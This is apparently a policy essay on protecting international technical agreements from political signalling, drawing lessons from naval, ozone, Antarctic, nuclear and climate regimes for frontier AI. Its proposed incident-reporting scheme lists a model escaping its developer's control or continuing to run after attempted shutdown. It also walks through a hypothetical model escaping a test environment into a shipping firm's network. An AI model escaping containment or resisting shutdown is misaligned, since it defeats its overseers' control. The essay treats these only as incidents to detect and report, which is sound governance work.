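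Politicians still interfered with meetings under the agreement. In 1985 a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, cut the social events from that year's review in protest, and the Soviets cancelled their visit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the American and Russian navies did not meet until June 2015, 19 months after their previous meeting, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015).

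The U.S. and Russian navies met again in Moscow in May 2021 for their annual consultations under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). It is unclear whether the consultations have continued since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A separate, high-level military dialogue stopped in 2021, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until February 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

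### Schedules that change without a new signature

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, has standing panels of scientists, engineers and economists that report to members at least every four years. If the panels find that industry could give up a chemical sooner, members can shorten its schedule. They try to agree by consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide as a last resort, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The new schedule then binds every member without ratification or a president's signature, which leaves little opportunity for a political gesture.

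Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol is difficult because each country must ratify an amendment. Members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, but the US Senate approved the amendment only in 2022, by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies had lobbied for it. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, and the amendment extends this to hydrofluorocarbons from 2033, so the companies would eventually have lost customers if the US had stayed out.

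The panels and independent monitoring also help members catch violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories, and emissions fell. This happened during a trade war between China and the United States.

### Claims that research cannot strengthen

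Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. Under ordinary international law, a state can strengthen a claim by being active in a territory, so each country would have reason to object to the others' research stations. Article IV of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty removes this reason by providing that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or damage a claim. Joining the treaty also doesn't weaken an existing claim or oblige anyone to recognise it, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

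Under the Antarctic Treaty, Argentina can build a station in territory that Britain claims without Britain having to protest. The two countries fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and both stayed in the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had reserved the right to make claims, also stayed in it for the rest of the Cold War. The treaty lets members inspect each other's stations, and American observers visited Soviet ones in the 1960s.

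Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty protects research better than it helps countries agree on new rules. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked large marine reserves around Antarctica. They can do this because the related body that manages fishing there decides by consensus.

### Inspectors and climate scientists under strain

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its staff report what they find, and a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations. This separates technical findings from political judgement, though the inspected state may not believe that it does.

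On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of bias and of giving the attackers a pretext. The finding followed years of questions from inspectors about undeclared nuclear material. But Iran could reasonably fear that attackers would use whatever it told the inspectors, whether or not the inspectors wanted that. Rules about the independence of the agency's staff cannot remove that fear while some member states are bombing another.

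Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve the summaries line by line, by consensus. This makes it harder for a government to reject the findings later, but gives each government a chance to soften or delay them. When Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel and 65 other bodies in January 2026, American scientists could still take part, because universities and scientific societies with observer status can nominate authors.

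The panel's scientific staff and planning are more exposed to political conflict. In February 2025, nearly a year before the order, the administration kept American officials away from a planning meeting in Hangzhou. Governments that did attend the panel's meetings that year could not agree on when its next reports should appear, so the American absence explains only part of the panel's difficulties.

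### The bodies that the United States stayed in

Romero and Patrick (2026) point out in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the US administration could have left many more organisations. The United States stayed in the UN bodies for telecommunications, civil aviation, nuclear energy and intellectual property, and in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

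Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told Congress that the United States belongs to technical bodies to influence their rules. Somebody will set the rules for radio spectrum, he argued, and pilots need a common language, which he wants to be English, so the United States has to be there to "fight, block, tackle, and win". By this reasoning, a technical body is safer from political conflict when its standards will affect a country whether or not the country belongs to it.

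Being technical or useful was not enough to protect a body. The 66 bodies included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories, which few people would call political. The United States also left the World Health Organization, and its health department then proposed spending about $2 billion to replicate the organisation's disease surveillance and emergency response.

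Some organisations kept American support by changing what they talked about. The head of the International Monetary Fund used the word "climate" six times in a 2024 speech and once in the equivalent speech in 2026. World Bank officials also played down their climate work, but the bank kept its commitment to put at least 35% of its lending into climate-related projects. In the year to June 2025, it classified 48% of its financing as having climate benefits. This kept the work going, but makes it harder for the public to see and defend.

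### Did the design matter?

The simplest objection is that these regimes survived because the great powers wanted them to. Survival by itself is also weak evidence of good design. The test-ban network has lasted 30 years, but at the yearly death rate of about 0.7% mentioned in the previous section, an ordinary international organisation would have about an 81% chance of lasting that long (0.993^30).

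The best evidence for the objection is the maritime safety agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998. It adopted many provisions of the 1972 naval agreement, including annual consultations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase sounded too much like the Cold War.

In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the fighter's pilot. Chinese vessels harassed American survey ships that year and again in 2002 and 2009. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, compared U.S.-Soviet and U.S.-Chinese relations and concluded that China's motives were the problem. By 1970 the Soviet Union feared that a collision could escalate into a wider war, it had spy ships of its own that the Americans could harass, and its relations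 with the United States were improving. China wanted to stop American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and dangerous manoeuvres were a way to do so.

The two navies behaved professionally when both were hunting pirates in the Gulf of Aden, which suggests that Chinese officers could follow the rules when it suited China. The comparison is imperfect because the 1998 agreement lacked the detailed rules of the older one, but Redden and Saunders think other maritime codes filled the gap.

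Interests therefore matter a great deal, and a good design can't replace them. However, a government can want one part of a regime and not another. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it, but American officials still want to know about other countries' nuclear explosions. In the five-state model, state A stayed out of a regime it valued because signing would have hurt it politically. If A could do the technical work without signing, it would take part. For the test ban, the politically awkward step was ratification, and countries could take part in the monitoring network without it.

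A treaty's design can also change countries' interests, so that they join without needing to become friendlier with its sponsors. China and India stayed out of the original Montreal Protocol but joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer members had agreed to a fund to help pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members gave them a further reason to join.

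In a smaller example from 1983, Soviet ships evidently wanted to obstruct the search near the wreck of the Korean airliner, but they stopped their harassment after a protest. Moscow may have been worried about escalation anyway, but the agreement gave its officers a routine way to back down. An Air University review of Winkler's book summarises the argument that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it.

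Most members of the World Trade Organization wanted to keep its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, but its rules let a single country stop it from working. Appointing judges required consensus, and the United States blocked every appointment from 2017, according to Romero and Patrick. The body needed three judges to hear a case, and in December 2019 it had too few to continue. The Biden administration kept up the blockade after taking over from Trump.

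### Which features protect the work

A regime is better protected from political conflict if its technical work continues until members decide to stop it. If the Antarctic Treaty's members agree on nothing this year, the territorial claims stay frozen and the research continues. The Montreal Protocol's existing schedules also stay in force. The Appellate Body, however, needed members to agree on a replacement every time a judge left, and the climate panel needs them to agree on a timetable for each round of reports. The drawback of continuing by default is that bad or outdated rules continue too, as when Russia's veto held up changes to Wassenaar's control lists. Montreal avoids much of this problem because a majority can change the schedules.

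Good evidence, mainly from the test-ban network, also supports separating the technical work from the legal step that attracts political attention. Separation works best when the technical work produces something that members want for themselves. Signatories get the network's data, which also help national centres issue tsunami warnings. The drawback in this case was that on-site inspection, the strongest check, never became available.

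The evidence is weaker for putting specialists in charge. The naval officers solved problems that diplomats might have made worse, and their yearly meetings gave them a place to raise complaints. But the 1998 agreement with China had similar meetings and much less success, and a defence secretary stopped the 1985 review with a single decision. Specialists can protect technical work from day-to-day politics only if their political superiors let them.

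No feature in these cases protects a regime from a shortage of money. States paid about 84% of their dues to the test-ban organisation in 2025, down from about 95% in 2024, and members froze its budget for 2026 and 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) described funding problems as a threat to the monitoring. Some monitoring stations are wearing out, and the organisation has told its members it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life.

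## How could frontier AI agreements be protected from political signalling?

Governments already do some technical work on frontier AI through bodies that don't depend on leaders signing a declaration. The table gives the positions of the two countries whose companies build most frontier models.

| Body | Purpose | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Shared methods for testing models | Member | Not a member |
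| International AI Safety Report | Regular review of the evidence on risks | Backed the first edition but not the 2026 one | Backed the 2026 edition |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yearly report for all UN members | Voted against appointing its members | Supports it |
| US–China incident channel | Alerts about serious AI incidents | Agreed to it | Agreed to it |

Each of them uses one or two of the designs below, so their records are the best evidence of how those designs work for AI.

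### A technical annex with its own members

An agreement could be split into a short declaration of aims, which leaders would sign, and a separate annex containing the definitions, tests and reporting forms. A country's testing institute could join the annex whether or not its leader had signed the declaration. A government that wanted the work but disliked the sponsor, like state A in the five-state model, could then take part without signing the declaration.

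The network of AI institutes works much like an annex without a declaration. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two months before Joe Biden left office, and its members described themselves as "technical organisations". They came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Trump's government then refused to sign the Paris summit statement and ordered the United States out of 66 other bodies. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute still listed all ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). All but the United States and South Korea had a leader who signed the September Call or the Paris Call at its launch.

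The network's technical work has also grown. In 2026 it completed its first joint guidance. This is meant for outside evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules to hold constant so that results are comparable, how to get a model to show its full ability, and what to log.

However, the network's ten members are all American partners of some kind, and no Chinese institute belongs. The network has never been tested by a dispute between rivals, so its survival may be due as much to good relations among its members as to its design. Each institute is also part of its government, and a single minister can withdraw it.

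An annex has a clear advantage in speed, because institute staff could revise it by majority vote without asking leaders to sign anything again. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN panel's estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months. If the drafters fixed a test for a year, models would be able to handle tasks three to eight times as large by the end of it. The drawback of an annex is that ministers would have to accept rules they had not approved one by one.

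### Did dropping "safety" protect the work?

Neutral wording is meant to keep a text from sounding as if it belongs to one political camp. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tried this at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of the technology, and does not mention politics. But two leading members, Britain and the United States, had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

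The work seems to have survived the name change. The joint guidance came afterwards, and members still work on dangerous capabilities. Canada's institute, for example, wrote about which test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards evaluators should keep secret. But nobody knows whether the United States would have left if the network had kept "safety" in its name, and the guidance might have appeared without the change.

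The network may have given up part of its purpose. In 2024 the institutes aimed to advance AI safety, but the UK government now describes their task as building shared ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do. An institute can measure how well a model helps with a cyberattack without having a view on whether the company should release it. If members ever want to agree on what result is too dangerous, they will have to reopen the question of safety, which the new name leaves out.

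Neutral terms can also become associated with one political side. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government's account of the agreement uses "AI" throughout. A technical text can avoid the problem by defining its subject with a number, such as the computing power used in training, and by giving incidents category codes.

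Some vocabulary for AI risk is already shared across the political divide. The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Experts at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that these categories also appear in Chinese AI law.

### Matching steps without a joint text

Two rivals can each announce the same step without signing a joint document, so neither side's allies have a signature to object to. The United States and China did this in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Scott Bessent proposed the incident alerts in September, he presented them as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, Stanciuc reported.

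Within a week both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, except that one uses "SI" and the other "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. By November, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

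The arrangement faced a small test on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met three days later. According to Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government had signed the declaration on military AI in Spain that February. It may have helped that American negotiators had kept chip controls out of the September talks, though three days is a very short time to judge by.

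Without a joint text, the two sides can also disagree about what they agreed, as they did over "super intelligence". On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or how the two sides would respond to an alert. Matching steps are also hard to extend to more states, because ten states that deal with each other in pairs need 45 separate understandings.

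It also matters which officials run the talks. Researchers at Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted after the May summit that trade negotiators now handled most of the AI talks. These teams meet often, which keeps a channel in use, but if the tariff talks collapsed, the AI talks could end too. In an earlier round of AI talks, China seemed to treat the dialogue as a pillar of good relations, while Washington seemed to treat it as a way to manage risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A government that regards a channel as a sign of friendship has a reason to close it when relations worsen, which is probably when it would be most useful.

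### Signing by chapter

Drafters could split a declaration into chapters that parties sign separately, as companies could with the EU's code. The United States did not join the September Call, in the same week that it agreed to share incident reports with China. If the Call had included a separate chapter on incidents, the United States could have signed it, although it might still have declined to appear on a list that others had organised.

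Letting parties accept chapters separately would also make their motives easier to judge. A government that refuses only the chapter on open-weight models is probably objecting to the text, while one that refuses every chapter, including those it already follows, is probably objecting to something else. The main drawback is that parties would choose the chapters they already follow. If most signatories accepted the chapter on publishing safety frameworks and few accepted the one on admitting outside evaluators, the sponsor could still announce a long list of names. Organisers can limit this by publishing a separate list of signatories for each chapter, with no combined total.

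Some commitments also depend on each other. An incident report is much more informative if the developer has already described what the model could do, so drafters would need to put such commitments in the same chapter.

### Neutral sponsors and independent authors

The September Call was politically safe to sign because no great power sponsored it, but that was not enough to bring in the United States or China. Scientific bodies have gone further by also excluding governments from the drafting.

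The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the EU each nominated an adviser, but more than 100 independent experts had full discretion over the content. Governments don't approve the report's wording, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The experts published the 2026 edition even though the United States withheld its support.

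The UN's AI panel is a harder case because the General Assembly had to appoint its 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Republic, an American newspaper, reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Although members serve as individuals, Ukraine abstained over the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

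Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN panel. They made no policy recommendations in its first report in July, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel from the accusation of regulating by stealth, which was close to the American complaint. It also leaves governments to decide how to respond, and they may do nothing. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other critics doubted that the panel had gone far enough, and wrote in the headline of an article that the report "does not establish its independence".

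Relying on the same well-known scientist in several places also carries a risk. Bengio leads or co-leads both reports and backed the Paris Call, so someone who distrusts the Call might discount the reports. Any agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

Two rivals could instead sponsor a text together. A joint American and Chinese text would be the best protection against blocs, because signing it could not show loyalty to one over the other. But it would contain only what both could accept, and other countries might suspect the two largest AI powers of writing rules to suit themselves.

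### Accepting each other's test results

Under mutual recognition, one country's institute would accept the results of another's tests instead of repeating them. This would protect a regime if rival forums formed, because a company could still take one set of tests and sell to both groups. Without it, the two groups could end up requiring incompatible tests. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese state research academy launched its own international initiative on model evaluation in July, and that experts thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

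Institutes have to agree on method first. Suppose two of them give the same model the same 200 hacking tasks. One allows ten attempts at each task, and the model solves 120 (60%). The other allows one attempt, and the model solves 84 (42%). If both governments require extra safeguards above 50%, the model needs them in only one country, although neither institute has made a mistake. The network's guidance on settings and scoring addresses this problem, but comparable results are only a precondition for recognition, and the network has not gone further.

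Institutes also have to trust each other not to favour their own country's companies. They could check by retesting a random sample of each other's results. If an institute falsified ten results and its partners retested one in five, they would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all ten. Many of the best Chinese models have public weights, so a foreign institute can retest them without permission. Most leading American models are closed, so a retest would need the company's permission. Beijing would surely notice that foreign institutes could check results on Chinese models more easily than its own institute could check results on American ones.

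### Rules that outlast an election

Governments could promise to write an agreement's technical content into their own law. If a new government then left the agreement, companies would still have to test and report until a majority in the legislature voted to repeal the statute. Countries kept enforcing existing entries on the Wassenaar control lists after Russia began blocking new ones, because those entries were already in national law.

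In the United States, the firmest rules so far come from the states. California's law SB 53 provides for reporting on four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues. Neither measure depends on which agreements a president signs abroad. Federal policy relies more on presidential documents, which the next president can replace. In June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and issued a new one.

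Legislators can soften laws, as diplomats can soften declarations. The EU, for example, recently postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Statutes also change slowly, and a number written into law this year may be useless in two years. A law could require companies to follow the current version of the technical annex, so that technical details could be updated without amending the statute. However, some constitutions limit how far a legislature can delegate such power to an outside body.

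### Rewards for audited conduct

Sponsors could reward parties for what an auditor finds rather than for signing. Companies might receive government contracts or faster export licences, and states might receive access to other members' test results. This arrangement produced the most work of any in the five-state model, but that result assumed a perfect auditor.

Doing the work left state D in that model with 1 point. If it does nothing, it receives its friends' reward of 3 points only if the auditor fails to notice. With a chance q of being caught, its expected gain is 3 × (1 − q), so it does the work only if

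1 > 3 × (1 − q), which means q > 2/3

An auditor who catches half of the cheats would therefore not change D's behaviour. State E, which gets nothing from doing the work, would cheat unless it was certain to be caught. Raising the reward would help. If it rose from 3 to 6, D would do the work whenever q, the chance of being caught, was above a third, since 4 > 6 × (1 − q).

American policy has some of the elements needed to protect agreements from political signalling. In May 2026, the government's testing centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it had earlier with Anthropic and OpenAI. The June executive order went less far. It lets companies give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release but, as Tanner and colleagues note, states no evaluative purpose for the access other than deciding whether the order covers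 the model. Taking part is therefore closer to signing a commitment than to being audited, because it shows that a company cooperates with the government.

Whoever controls the reward can attach political conditions to it. Trump's June memorandum ordered officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The government could use the same purchasing power to reward safe conduct, but companies might reasonably worry that the definition of safe conduct would change the next year. An auditor outside the government, applying published criteria, would reduce that worry.

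### An incident-reporting scheme among rivals

Suppose the United States, China, Britain, France and Singapore want to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Each publishes its own notice adopting the same numbered annex, so there is no joint ceremony and no list of founders. The rules might be these:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What do members report? | **Category 1:** a model enters a computer system outside its developer's control without permission. **Category 2:** a model keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it. **Category 3:** someone steals the weights of a frontier model. **Category 4:** someone uses a model to disrupt an essential service. |
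| How quickly? | A first notice within 24 hours of confirming the incident and a fuller one within 15 days |
| To whom? | The developer tells a technical agency at home, which tells a small secretariat |
| Who sees the alert? | Every member's agency: the category, the time, the sector affected, whether the incident is over and what defenders should look for |
| Who sees the details? | Only members whose systems the incident affected |
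| What does the public see? | Figures for each category twice a year, and a fuller account of each incident after two years |
| What does nobody send? | Model weights, methods for defeating safeguards, or data on weapons |
| What if a member leaves? | It gives 90 days' notice, keeps what it has received and loses access to new details. It can still send alerts, and it still receives those about its own systems. It can return by reopening its agency's line. |

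Suppose a model being tested at an American company escapes its test environment on a Monday and enters the network of a Singaporean shipping firm. The company tells the American agency, which sends a Category 1 alert on Tuesday. Singapore's agency also receives the details it needs to remove the model. The Chinese agency learns that a shipping firm was hit and which network traffic to look for, but not which company's model was responsible. If it finds the same traffic in Shanghai, it becomes an affected member and can ask for the details.

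A government will report an incident only if hiding it seems riskier. Suppose reporting causes it 2 points of embarrassment and being caught hiding the incident causes 10. It should then report if the chance of being caught is above 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The chance is probably higher than that for a break-in abroad, because the victim may notice. It is much lower for a model that resisted shutdown inside a laboratory and harmed nobody. Members should therefore expect good reporting in Categories 1 and 4 and patchy reporting in Category 2, at least until outside evaluators work inside the laboratories.

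The exit rule is generous because so much of the world's AI computing power is in two countries. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If incidents roughly follow computing power, an American exit would leave the scheme covering a quarter of them, and the exit of both would leave a tenth. Stronger penalties for leaving wouldn't recover that coverage. Letting the agencies keep exchanging urgent alerts might recover some of it, while still allowing politicians in the departing government to announce a withdrawal. A government could then leave, contribute nothing and still receive warnings, but the others would probably accept this because an intruder in its systems could spread to theirs.

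Much of the vocabulary for classifying incidents already exists. The OECD has a taxonomy of incidents, and in the Government of the Netherlands' copy of the Paris Call, signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control. The US–China channel has the right members but no public thresholds. A scheme like this one might begin in that channel with a single category, and admit others once the two agencies had exchanged some real alerts.

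### Objections

The most basic objection is that technical choices are political too. The network's guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, so an institute that adopts it is adopting partly American methods. Reporting rules also favour some companies over others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see misuse and must report it, while one that publishes the weights often can't see misuse and will appear to have less of it. The drafters of an annex can't remove these effects, but they can publish whom each rule disadvantages and review the rules at fixed intervals. They can also balance one choice against another, for example by making developers of open-weight models assess foreseeable misuse before release. Britain's delegate similarly urged members of the UN panel to publish how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. A government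 that loses out under a published rule can dispute that rule instead of having to reject the whole agreement.

Insulated bodies may also lose money and authority. The test-ban organisation has kept its network running but has trouble collecting dues. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which discusses the panel's findings, is currently due to meet only once more, and Washington sent a White House adviser to its first session instead of a minister. The network of institutes can advise evaluators but cannot bind them. This objection is largely right, and any of these designs would trade some authority for durability. The trade is worth making where members want the product for their own use, as with incident alerts, because they will then fund it even without public attention. It is not worth making for decisions such as halting a dangerous model, which need a government's full authority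 and belong in national law.

Secrecy is harder to defend. An incident scheme that keeps rivals' embarrassing reports secret also protects companies and officials who made mistakes. The American process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" is classified. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, withholding only sensitive details such as weapons data or ways around a model's safeguards. The two-year rule in the example follows the same idea. It could fail if members found reasons to extend every deadline, so each country should also let a legislative committee read the files. That works better in Britain than in China, where the committee would have no opposition members, and members of the scheme would have to accept that difference.

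Verification of AI is also immature. The UN panel found that reliable methods of control lag behind what AI agents can do, and the experts at the July meeting complained that outsiders could see little of how companies reduce risks internally. No auditor can certify that a frontier model is safe, but auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether a report arrived within 24 hours and whether a board delayed a release after a warning. Rewards and penalties should depend on these kinds of facts until the science improves. A company could still pass every check with a dangerous model, so governments should not rely on audits alone.
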